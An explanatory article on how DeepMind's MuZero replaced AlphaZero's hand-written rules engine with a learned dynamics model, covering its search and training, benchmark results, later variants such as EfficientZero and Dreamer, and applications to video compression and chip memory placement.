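# MuZero's learned dynamics model and the replacement of hand-given environment rules

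## What did AlphaZero use its built-in rules for?

MuZero is a computer program that learns to play games and plans its moves by looking ahead. The AI company DeepMind introduced it in 2019 as the successor to AlphaZero, its 2017 program, which had reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Both programs choose a move by building a tree of possible continuations and favouring the moves that lead to good results. AlphaZero computed those continuations with a rules engine, a hand-written program that gives the legal moves, the next position and the result for any position in a game. MuZero's search replaces the rules engine with a neural network that learned from experience.

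Replacing hand-given rules with a learned model matters beyond games because practical problems are often too messy to reduce to simple rules. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) explains that earlier look-ahead programs needed either the rules of the game or an accurate simulator, a program that computes what follows an action in some environment. A rules engine is an exact simulator. People can also open, read and edit a rules engine, but it is less obvious what they can do with the numbers inside a trained network. What MuZero gained and gave up therefore depends on how AlphaZero used its rules.

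### States, actions and rewards

AlphaZero and MuZero both use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state, the system takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In chess, the states are positions, the actions are moves, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A state must include everything that affects what can happen next. In chess, that includes where the pieces are, whether each side may still castle, how many times the position has occurred, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. AlphaZero's input contained all of this information.

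Such a problem is formally called a Markov decision process. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides a model of it into two components, one that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and one that predicts the reward. Whatever a planner uses to make these predictions is its world model, so AlphaZero's world model was its rules engine.

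A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward expected from that state onwards. In a video game that awards points during play, this total is u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where u is the reward at each step and γ is a number no greater than 1. Setting γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In chess, γ is 1 and only the final result contributes, so a value of 0.6 means an average result of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1.

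### The network and its training

Chess programs have long combined a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores the positions the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also identifies it in Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote the evaluation functions in these programs by hand. Stockfish, the champion engine that AlphaZero later faced, used a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

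Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe "thousands of rules and heuristics" in such engines, none of which AlphaZero used. "Rules" here means advice about how to win. AlphaZero was still given the rules of the game itself, such as how a bishop moves and when a game is drawn.

A neural network replaced the advice. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write it as (p, v) = f_θ(s) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. From a position s, with parameters θ, the network computes a list p of move probabilities and a number v, its estimate of the final result.

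The parameters start out random. The program then plays both sides of a game, with a tree search at every turn, and at the end the rules engine scores the final position as z. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term shrinks as the value estimate approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as p approaches π, the move probabilities from the search, which are generally better than the network's own output because the search looks ahead. The third discourages large parameters. The improved network guides the search in the next games, which supply new training data. For chess, this cycle ran for nine hours and 44 million games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *Science* a year later, reported a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times,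 lost 6 and drew the rest.

### The tree search

AlphaZero searches by Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006. Plaat recounts that generations of programmers before then had grown up with minimax, which tries every move, whereas the newer method samples moves and deliberately misses some. The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is a move, and each further node is the position that the move leads to. The tree grows by one node with each search pass (the papers call it a simulation), which goes from the root to a new node and back. AlphaZero made 800 search passes for each move during training.

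A pass begins by selecting a path. At each node s the search takes the move a with the highest score

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average value found so far beyond that move. P is the policy prior, the probability the network initially assigns to the move. N(s) counts the passes through the node, N(s,a) counts those that took this particular move, and C is a factor that starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. Suppose 100 passes have gone through a node and two moves have equal averages. One has a prior of 0.4 and has had 49 passes, so its bonus is about 0.10. The other has a prior of 0.1 and has had 4 passes, so its bonus is about 0.25, and the next pass takes it. The prior therefore influences the search most early on, and the average values gradually matter more as passes accumulate.

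When the path reaches the edge of the tree, the search adds a new node. The network supplies a value for the new position and priors for the moves available from it. The search then uses this value to update the average and count for each branch on the path, counting what is good for White as bad for Black. After the last pass, in match play, AlphaZero chooses the move at the root with the most passes.

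Older versions of the method relied even more on the rules. According to Charles University's *NPFL139, Lecture 11*, the evaluation step played on from the new node until the game ended and used the outcome. In the standard version, according to the documentation of OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, these playouts use random moves and the search starts from a uniform prior. AlphaZero gets both the value and the prior from its network, so it does not need to run the engine to the end of a game from every new node, but it still needs the engine for each step inside the tree.

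### Three uses of the rules

In an appendix comparing AlphaZero with MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues list three things AlphaZero's search used the rules for: finding the position that follows each move, determining which moves are available at each node, and detecting the end of the game. MuZero replaces the rules with a single learned model in all three cases.

A very short game illustrates each of them. The documentation of python-chess, an open-source rules engine, uses the scholar's mate as an example: 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nf6 4. Qxf7, checkmate. AlphaZero needed an engine that produces the same results as python-chess. Suppose AlphaZero plays White and starts its search after Black's second move, with the white queen on h5.

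When the search follows the bishop's move to c4, the engine works out the resulting position without the network. It moves the bishop, passes the turn to Black and updates its counters. It does the same for Black's knight move to f6 and for the queen's move to f7, where it also removes the captured pawn. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, a copy of DeepMind's outline of the program posted by the GitHub user erenon (2018), shows that each pass copies the current game and applies every move on the path to the copy. The network therefore receives a true chess position to evaluate however deep the path runs, and errors cannot build up from one step to the next.

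AlphaZero also uses the list of legal moves to exclude illegal moves from its policy output. For chess, this output has a fixed layout of 4,672 entries: 64 squares from which to pick up a piece, times 73 ways of moving it. Nearly all of them are impossible in any given position. At the start of a game White has 20 legal moves, and the python-chess example shows that a8a1 (Black's rook sliding the whole length of the board) is not among them. Silver and colleagues set the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescale the others to add up to one, an operation known as masking. After Black's knight reaches f6, the queen's capture on f7 is legal. The layout also has an entry for moving the queen from h5 to e8, through the f7 pawn and onto the king's square, but masking sets its probability to zero.

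AlphaZero masked illegal moves at every node of the search tree, including positions that existed only inside the search. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the guide to an open-source chess engine with the same design, defines the policy as a probability distribution over legal moves. AlphaZero's policy fit that definition only because the built-in rules supplied the list of legal moves.

Once the queen has taken on f7, the engine tests whether the game is over. Black's king is in check. It cannot capture the queen, which the bishop on c4 protects, and it has no safe square to go to, so the engine reports checkmate. On this path the search goes no further, and it backs up the exact result, a win for White, where at any other new node it would have used the network's estimate. That result lowers the standing of Black's knight move, and later passes turn to better replies such as a pawn to g6, which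 blocks the queen's way to f7. (The outline that erenon copied is simpler on this point: its search loop calls the network at every new node and tests for the end of the game only between real moves. Both papers describe the exact result as part of the search.)

AlphaZero also used the rules outside the search. The engine scored each finished training game, and the loss used that score as z. The built-in knowledge that Silver and colleagues list includes the grid-shaped inputs and outputs, the encoding of castling and repetition, and a limit on the length of games. They also set the amount of random exploration in the search according to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

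### What people designed and what training produced

People designed AlphaZero's rules engine, search procedure, input and output layout, and loss. Training produced the parameters θ, which determine the policy and value estimates. The pseudocode puts the rules and the learned parameters in separate components. Game lists legal moves, applies a move, detects the end of the game and gives the score. Network takes an encoded position and returns a value and a policy, and it cannot alter Game. AlphaZero made only legal moves even at the start of training, when its parameters were random and it played very badly.

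The engine could be exact because the rules define the game, leaving no further facts about chess for a correct program to miss. When new rules in July 2014 made a fivefold repetition an automatic draw, chess itself changed, and python-chess is right about such positions because its programmers added the rule. A weather model, by contrast, can follow its own equations perfectly and still be wrong about tomorrow's weather. The engine is exact only for the game its designers specify. DeepMind's outline stops training games of chess after 512 moves, and the program counts them as draws, which no tournament would do. An exact engine also doesn't guarantee good play, because the values that guide the search are still estimates.

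### Four abilities that the engine gave its designers

Controllability here means that a system's designers can forbid an action, read the plan, change a rule or a goal, and check the result.

Designers could forbid a move by removing it from the engine's list of legal moves. The mask would then exclude it from every node of the search tree.

People could read AlphaZero's plan because each node in its search tree corresponded to a position that can be set up on a board. Silver and colleagues printed the tree for a position from one of the games against Stockfish, showing the ten most visited positions after 100 search passes, 1,000, and so on up to a million. It shows that the search explored one pawn move, 30. c6, before AlphaZero settled on another, 30. d5. The printed values don't show how the network arrived at them.

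Designers could change a rule or a goal by editing the rules engine. The python-chess library includes variants such as Three-check, in which a player wins by giving a third check, and Giveaway, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. The search would apply the new rules correctly from the first move, but a network trained on ordinary chess would need retraining to play these variants well.

Programmers could also test the rules engine separately from the network, against known answers. The standard test in chess, perft, counts all the move sequences that an engine generates to a given depth (20 after one move, 400 after two) and compares the totals with published ones. Bryant, who wrote the chess program Colossus, warned against trusting perft too far in *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!*, after his automated tests had left him ready to bet a large sum that his new code had no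 bugs. Matching totals do not prove an engine correct, but a mistake in the engine is in a particular line of code, where a programmer can find and fix it.

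## How does MuZero search ahead without being given the rules?

MuZero runs almost the same tree search as AlphaZero, but each node in its tree is a latent state instead of a position from the rules engine. A latent state (called a hidden state in the papers) is a list of numbers that a neural network computes. Three learned functions replace AlphaZero's rules engine and neural network.

### Three learned functions

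The representation function h converts the observations so far into the latent state at the root of the tree:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).

The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).

The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network did for real positions:

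pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

Here t counts real moves and k counts imagined steps from the root. An observation is a board position in chess and a screen image in Atari 2600 console games, a standard test for reinforcement learning.

Suppose MuZero plays White in the scholar's mate and starts its search after Black's second move, with the white queen on h5. The function h reads the recent board positions and produces s⁰, which in chess is a stack of 256 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. To try the bishop's move to c4, the program adds eight grids that encode the move. One marks the square the piece leaves, two describe the target square, and five encode pawn promotion. The function g computes s¹ from this input, and f then gives a value for s¹ and priors for Black's replies.

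No program moves the bishop during the search. The latent state s¹ doesn't have to match the board after the bishop's move because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain, the latent state has no meaning beyond its use in predicting policies, values and rewards. Many other world models can display what they predict. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) includes a decoder in the standard design to turn latent states back into observations, but MuZero doesn't have one.

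Only h receives observations. Below the root, g takes its own earlier output as input, so a mistake at one step can affect every later step on that path. The original g is also deterministic, so the same action in the same latent state always leads to the same next state.

### The loss and its targets

MuZero collects its training data by playing, with a tree search before each move. It stores the observations, the actions taken, the rewards received and the results of the searches. Training then picks a moment t from a stored game. The function h encodes the observations up to t, and g is applied five times in a row, using the five actions that MuZero actually took next. This repeated application is called unrolling, and the number of steps is K = 5. At every step the loss compares the network's predictions with the record of the same moment in the real game:

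l = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀ᴷ lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + c‖θ‖².

As in AlphaZero, the policy term lᵖ compares the predicted policy p with π, the share of search passes each action received when MuZero searched at that point in the game.

The value term lᵛ compares the predicted value v with z. In board games z is the final result. Atari games can last for half an hour and award points along the way, so there MuZero adds up the next n = 10 rewards and uses an estimate for everything after them:

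zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ.

The last quantity, ν, is the value that the search assigned to the situation n steps later, and γ is 0.997.

The reward term lʳ compares the predicted reward r with u, the reward the environment returned. Its sum starts at k = 1 because no imagined action comes before the root. MuZero omits this term in board games because these games give no reward before the end. The final term discourages large parameters, as in AlphaZero.

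Atari scores vary widely between games, which makes training with a plain squared error unstable. MuZero therefore compresses each target, expresses it as weights on the whole numbers from −300 to 300, and trains the network to predict those weights. For example, a compressed target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4.

The loss does not compare latent states with anything. The function g is trained only by errors in the predicted policies, values and rewards, which are used to correct all three functions at once. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study, treats this implicit learning of the dynamics as one of three defining features of the MuZero approach. The other two are using a stack of past observations as input, and predicting costs (rewards with the sign reversed), values and actions from latent states.

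Several earlier systems had trained models in this way. The predictron (2017) unrolled an abstract model to predict values, but it had no actions. TreeQN (2018) added actions and built a small tree search into the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider value prediction networks (2017) perhaps the closest forerunner. These networks unrolled a learned model along real actions and searched with it, but they did not predict a policy, so only values guided the search. All of these systems aimed for what the MuZero paper calls value equivalence, which means that from the same starting point, the model should give the same total reward as the real environment, regardless of its other errors. MuZero combined such a model with AlphaZero's policy prior and search.

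### One search pass after another

As in AlphaZero, a search pass repeatedly takes the action with the highest score

Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)) · [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)].

Q, P and N(s,a) mean the same as in AlphaZero's formula. N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions at the node. The bracket is AlphaZero's slowly growing factor C written out in full. With c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, the factor is only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

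When a pass reaches an action that the search has not tried from that node, MuZero calls the dynamics function g once to get the reward and the new latent state, and the prediction function f once to get the value and the priors. It stores the results in the tree so that later passes along the same path can reuse them. A pass therefore takes about as much computation as one in AlphaZero.

The search then works back along the path. For each action on it, the search forms an estimate G of the total reward from that point on, by adding the predicted rewards on the rest of the path to the value of the new leaf and discounting each by γ for every step of delay. It updates the statistics as follows:

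Q ← (N · Q + G) / (N + 1), and then N ← N + 1.

Suppose a node has two actions, A and B, and the search has visited each of them once. Their priors are 0.6 and 0.4, and their values are 0.2 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. N(s) is 2, and the bracket is almost exactly 1.25. The scores are

A: 0.2 + 0.6 · (√2 / 2) · 1.25 ≈ 0.73

B: 0.5 + 0.4 · (√2 / 2) · 1.25 ≈ 0.85

so the next pass takes B. It reaches a new leaf, to which f assigns a value of only 0.1. The average for B falls to (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3, and its count rises to 2. The scores are now

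A: 0.2 + 0.6 · (√3 / 2) · 1.25 ≈ 0.85

B: 0.3 + 0.4 · (√3 / 3) · 1.25 ≈ 0.59

and the following pass takes A. B still has the better average, but A has the higher prior and fewer visits.

In Atari games the values have no fixed upper limit, and a Q of several thousand would outweigh the rest of the formula, so MuZero rescales Q using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. If these are 200 and 700, an action worth 450 counts as 0.5. The designers chose this over entering each game's maximum score by hand because they wanted to avoid giving the program such knowledge.

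After the last pass, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities and samples its action from them. In Atari training, each action's probability is proportional to N^(1/T), where N is its visit count and T falls from 1 to 0.25 as training proceeds. If two actions have 30 and 20 visits, the first has a 60% chance when T is 1 and about an 84% chance when T is 0.25.

### What replaces each use of the rules

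Where AlphaZero's engine worked out the next position, MuZero's g supplies the next latent state at every step inside the tree.

MuZero still gets the legal moves from the real game, but only at the root of its search tree, because the root corresponds to the actual board position. It masks all other moves there. Deeper in the tree it masks nothing, so two moves below the root, for example, only a low prior probability discourages the search from moving a queen from h5 through the pawn on f7 to e8.

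Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. Each policy target π comes from a search that masks illegal moves at its root, so it gives those moves a probability of exactly zero, and unrolling trains the network to match such targets up to five steps ahead. Because the network learns which moves are legal statistically, it can still give an illegal move a tiny nonzero prior, which matters if designers want to forbid an action altogether.

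MuZero's search also treats finished games like any other position. When the queen gives mate on f7, MuZero takes the value from f, as at any other node, and later passes may add moves after the mate. To keep these moves harmless, training treats the end of the game as an absorbing state, one that stays the same whatever action follows. If a training sample starts just before the bishop's move to c4, the third unrolled step is the mating capture, and the fourth and fifth lie beyond the end of the game, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

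### What people still supply

The game itself is the largest thing people still supply. Each time MuZero makes a real move in chess, a rules engine updates the board and lists the legal replies, and it determines the result when the game ends. MuZero learned from millions of positions in games run by such an engine. Atari games run on an emulator, a program that reproduces the console exactly. The rewards also come from the engine or emulator, so people decide what counts as winning.

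People also choose the set of actions. In chess, this is a fixed list of moves, including illegal ones, and in Atari it is 18 joystick and button combinations. MuZero can learn that an action is useless, but it cannot discover one that is missing from the list.

The input encoding also contains some knowledge of the rules. For Go and shogi, MuZero receives the last 8 board positions, as AlphaZero did. For chess, the designers raised this to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. Chess allows a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is 100 positions, so a person who knew nothing about chess would have had no reason to choose that number.

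Finally, programmers build turn-taking into the search for two-player games. The network outputs a policy, a value and a reward, none of which shows whose move it is, so the search has to count a good result for White as a bad one for Black at alternate levels of the tree.

MuZero could not have trained without a program that enforced the rules of these games. DeepMind's announcement described it as mastering them "without rules", and the 2019 paper said it did so "without any knowledge of the game rules". Both phrases fairly describe the search below the root but are misleading about the system as a whole.

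MuZero differs from AlphaZero in how it uses that program. AlphaZero's engine had to work out the results of moves in positions that nobody had reached, on each of 800 passes for every move played. MuZero's engine only has to list the legal moves in the current position and report what happened after the move that was played. The physical world can meet part of this much weaker requirement. A robot that pushes a cup can observe where the cup went, but it cannot restore the earlier state and try a different push. The physical world does not provide a list of legal actions or a score.

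### Results in 2019 and 2020

For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate games and 16 to train the network. When both programs ran 800 search passes per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so replacing the engine with a learned model did not reduce playing strength at this search length. MuZero's network was also smaller, with 16 processing blocks to AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the latent state may carry forward computation from earlier nodes, so that each use of g deepens the analysis of the position.

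Atari was the harder test for planning. Earlier programs that learned a model and searched with it had done worse there than model-free programs, which learn a policy or values directly and do not look ahead. On the usual Atari scale, 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. With 50 search passes per decision, MuZero reached a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999% over 57 games. R2D2, the best model-free program until then, had reached a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. The median is more informative because a few games with scores above 25,000% pull up the mean.

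In the same results, MuZero clearly failed at some games. According to the supplement to Schrittwieser and colleagues' 2020 article, it scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753, and almost nothing in Venture. It did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. Scores for the same game also varied a good deal between training runs. Ten runs of Q*bert averaged about 237,000 points with a standard deviation of about 193,000, while the main table lists 72,276.

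These results took 20 billion frames of play. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze was designed to learn from fewer frames. It searches stored observations again with the latest network, which gives better policy targets without new play. These searches provided the policy target in 80% of training updates. With 200 million frames, a hundredth of the original amount, Reanalyze reached a median score of 731%, against 431% for the best model-free program with the same number of frames.

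Schrittwieser and colleagues used Ms. Pac-Man to test how much the search contributed to learning. They kept the network size and amount of training the same, but removed the search and trained with Q-learning, a standard model-free method. This version improved more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. In another test, MuZero learned to play well with only six search passes per move, fewer than the number of available actions. The researchers take this to mean that the network generalises between actions and situations, so the search does not need to try every action.

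### Learning from two hours of play

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the main extensions of MuZero. Stochastic MuZero handles environments that involve chance. Sampled MuZero considers only a sample of the possible actions, so it can work with continuous actions such as the force applied by a motor. Gumbel MuZero also starts from a sample, but it repeatedly discards the weaker half and so needs fewer search passes.

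EfficientZero (2021) modified MuZero to learn from less data. On the Atari 100k benchmark, a program gets 400,000 frames of each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. EfficientZero added a loss term that pulls the latent state predicted by g towards the one that h computes from the next real observation. This gives the predicted latent state a target to match, which MuZero's lacks, though the target is itself an output of the network. EfficientZero V2 keeps this term, uses a search like Gumbel MuZero's that also works for continuous actions, and recalculates the value targets for old data with new searches.

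The table gives Atari 100k scores as percentages of the human tester's score. Wang and colleagues report the first five rows, and *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports the last two.

| System | Approach | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | tree search | 56% | 23% |
| DreamerV3 | policy trained inside a world model | 112% | 49% |
| EfficientZero | tree search | 195% | 109% |
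| BBF | no world model | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | tree search | 243% | 129% |
| UniZero, one network per game | tree search | 38% | 21% |
| ScaleZero, one network for all games | tree search | 39% | 16% |

With so little data, the original MuZero was well below human level. EfficientZero scored much higher by training the model better, though BBF also did very well without a world model. On simulated control tasks with numerical inputs, EfficientZero V2 averaged 723 points, behind the 741 of TD-MPC2, a rival planner. But it did much less computation per decision, predicting 32 imagined states to TD-MPC2's 9,216.

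### One network for many tasks

The last two rows of the table belong to a branch with a different aim. *UniZero* (2024) replaced MuZero's step-by-step dynamics function with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, so that it could refer back to earlier steps. It did much better than older designs on tasks that require long memory. It could also learn all 26 Atari games with one network, which the paper reported performed about as well as a separate network for each game.

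When Pu and colleagues trained UniZero on eight Atari games at once, it continued to play Pong well, but its score in Seaquest rose and then collapsed, while a growing share of the network's units stopped responding. Their own system, ScaleZero, sends different tasks through different parts of the network. This raised a single network's mean score over the 26 games from 31% to 39%.

*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) does considerably better at this without MuZero's search, reporting 110% on Atari 100k with a single network. The training setups differ, so small gaps between these papers' results mean little, but this gap is large.

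### Rivals and successors in 2025 and 2026

The best-known alternatives to MuZero and its successors are the Dreamer programs, which learn a world model and then train a policy on sequences that the model generates, with no tree search. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, whose model learns mainly by reconstructing observations, whereas MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

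Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a model on recorded video of Minecraft and then improved the policy entirely inside that model. Reaching a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. MuZero, by contrast, needed a program to enforce the rules throughout its training. Hafner and colleagues point out that practising in the real world can be slow and unsafe for a robot.

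Much of the recent research building on MuZero concerns the latent state and the speed of the search. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) divide the latent state into "slots", one for each object in the scene. Across eight visual tasks, their program scored higher on average than competing programs early in training. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds a similar idea on EfficientZero V2. In *TransZero*, Malmsten and Böhmer (2025) had the network predict many future latent states at once instead of one after another, which made planning and learning up to eleven times faster in two simple test environments.

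The strongest recent result for this line of research is in simulated robotics. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) extended EfficientZero V2 to learn many tasks together on HumanoidBench, a set of whole-body tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. They argue that walking and crawling need different policies but obey the same physics, so every task provides useful data for a shared dynamics function. Performance improved as they trained on more tasks at once, with total practice held fixed. Their program solved or set the best result on 7 of 9 tasks without hand control and 10 of 14 with it. Its network has 16 million parameters, compared with a billion for the strongest rival, a model-free program called BRC.

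This program also brings back a hand-written mask inside the search to exclude actions that do not belong to the current task. The mask is fixed for each task, so the search can apply it at any node without interpreting the latent state. Legal chess moves, by contrast, depend on the position, so MuZero would need the board to mask illegal moves inside the search.

Liu and colleagues report two limitations. The program did worse than BRC on a difficult sitting task, perhaps because the robot's contact with its own body is hard to predict. The tree search also takes computing time at every decision, which could make it too slow for a real robot that has to correct its movements many times a second.

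## Why do most real-world problems lack a usable simulator?

Few simulators outside games can match AlphaZero's engine, which computed exact results from any position hundreds of times before each real move. Sometimes nobody can write down what follows an action. In other cases a simulator exists but runs too slowly, needs information that nobody has, or produces results that differ from what really happens.

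### What stands in the way

The dynamics of everyday objects can be hard to write down, even for a simple robot task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) gave a two-armed robot the task of putting a brown bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag. A physics simulator would need a digital copy of the bag and figures for how its fabric bends, stretches and slides. Physicists know the laws of mechanics, but nobody has these figures for every bag. Choromanski and colleagues describe physics simulators as difficult to tune, especially for liquids and soft objects. Making the simulated camera images look real can take experts months.

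In other problems, an exact answer exists but takes too long to get. In *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023) worked on a compiler, a program that translates software into instructions for a chip. They wanted the translated software to run fast, and measuring its speed exactly meant compiling and running it. Compiling could take tens of minutes. Their search made 400 passes for each decision, so at ten minutes per pass, a single decision would have taken almost three days.

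Other people on the road react to what a car does. If it edges out at a junction, an approaching driver may brake, swerve or speed up. Chess has an opponent too, but the rules limit the opponent's replies and both players want to win, so AlphaZero could use one network to predict the moves of both sides. No rule book lists everything other drivers might do, or what they want. *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real intersections in a simulator, points out that researchers cannot repeat a test at a real one because the traffic is different every time. Controlling the traffic artificially could endanger other road users.

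A simulator also needs a state to start from, and a robot or car sees only part of its surroundings. Choromanski and colleagues used four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each of the robot's wrists, because a single view misses too much. Even four cameras can't show the bottom of a closed bag. Oh explains that many world models use earlier observations to estimate what is out of sight. If that estimate is wrong, even a perfect simulator will predict from the wrong starting state.

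Driving simulators exist, but they differ from real roads. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of this difference, which researchers call the reality gap. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates false confidence because it misses faults that appear on the road. A simulator can also produce false alarms, leading engineers to look for faults the real car doesn't have. The review cites studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. An obviously unrealistic car model may have no effect on a test, while a slightly wrong road marking could change where the system steers.

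### Compressing video with MuZero

When DeepMind announced MuZero's results in 2020, Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped its ideas would help in robotics, industrial systems and other settings with unknown rules. Two applications that DeepMind researchers published over the next three years were in software, where programs could already compute what an action would do.

Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, applied MuZero to VP9, a video format that streaming services use widely. The encoder compresses a video one frame at a time, and for each frame a controller chooses a whole number from 0 to 255. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more data. The controller tries to get the best picture quality for the whole video within a target bitrate, the amount of data per second. It has to plan ahead because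 data used early in the video is not available later. If a video starts with a person talking and ends with a sports scene, the sports scene needs more of the data.

MuZero replaced the controller in libvpx, an open-source encoder. It received the target, the quality and size of the frames encoded so far, and statistics about every frame from a preliminary pass over the video. During training, it made 200 search passes before each choice. At the end of a video, it scored +1 if it had done better than a running average of its earlier results for the same video and target, and −1 if it had done worse. This comparison prioritized staying within the target over picture quality. Mandhane and colleagues also tried a standard method that subtracts a penalty for exceeding the target, but it was hard to tune and left much of the available data unused.

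Mandhane and colleagues also trained MuZero's network to predict the quality and size of the last encoded frame and of the finished video. They found these extra predictions crucial for learning dynamics that the search could use. The original MuZero had learned board games by predicting policies and values alone, but that was not enough for video encoding.

On 3,062 test clips of five seconds each, MuZero used on average 4.72% less data than libvpx for the same quality. A variant that was also rewarded for saving data used 6.28% less. The libvpx controller exceeded the target in 64% of tests, against 20% for MuZero and 16% for the variant. The savings were calculated using PSNR, which compares the pixels of the original and compressed videos. With VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers perceive, they were only 0.53% and 1.88%.

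A simulator was available in this case, because the encoder is an ordinary program and running it gives the exact result of any choice. Mandhane and colleagues call it a black box because no explicit equation describes it, which rules out methods such as linear programming but not tree search. The encoder was probably too slow to use inside the search. Training used 400 million frames and took 15 hours, with 3,000 processor cores running the encoder. If all the cores were busy throughout, each encoded about 2.5 frames per second. Searching with the encoder would have meant encoding at least one extra frame on each of the search's 200 passes, or about 200 times as much work. With a learned model, MuZero only had to run the encoder for the choices it actually made.

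Even search with the learned model was too slow for practical use, so Mandhane and colleagues turned it off in the final tests. The finished controller uses the number with the highest probability under the network's policy, which learned from tree searches during training.

### Placing data in a chip's memory

Wang and colleagues' compiler prepares machine-learning programs for one of Google's TPU chips, which has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. The compiler has to decide which blocks of data go into the fast memory, and when. Wang and colleagues turned this into a single-player game. For each block, the player copies it into fast memory, keeps a copy that is already there, or leaves it in slow memory. Some programs have around 10,000 instructions, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible games, compared with about 10¹²⁰ for chess.

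People had written exact rules for this game, so a program could list the legal moves and compute the next state after any of them. AlphaZero could therefore have played it. Wang and colleagues tested a search that used the true rules but had no learned policy or values. It did worse than the full system, as did a version that learned without searching. These tests show that search and learning both helped, but not that a learned dynamics function worked better than the exact rules would have.

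Because compiling took so long, the game scored MuZero on an estimate of the time saved instead of the finished program's actual speed. The score added up the time that each block was expected to save by being in fast memory. Wang and colleagues based these savings on measurements of the real chip, timing each instruction with its data in up to 256 different arrangements. The rules also relied on the assumption that the chip moves one block at a time between its memories, which is not always true.

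Wang and colleagues trained a new network for each of 60 programs, for up to 24 hours. MuZero made 33 of them faster than the standard compiler did, with an average improvement of 0.59% over all 60. The best result was 87% faster, but the worst program ran at about half its usual speed. A combined version keeps whichever solution is faster, so it never does worse than the standard compiler, and its average improvement was 4.05%.

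To find out why some programs became slower, Wang and colleagues examined the three best and three worst results, comparing the game scores of ten MuZero solutions for each program with their real running times. A correlation near −1 means that higher scores went with shorter running times, as intended. If the correlation is near 0, the score barely predicted real speed.

| Program | Speed relative to the standard compiler | Correlation between score and running time |
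|---|---|---|
| inference_lstm | 1.88 | −0.996 |
| wavenet_coherent_batch32 | 1.33 | −0.999 |
| alexnet_train_batch_32 | 1.17 | −0.958 |
| mlperf_nmt_1_shard_batch_64 | 0.79 | −0.542 |
| rnn_6 | 0.55 | 0.030 |
| rnn_7 | 0.49 | −0.077 |

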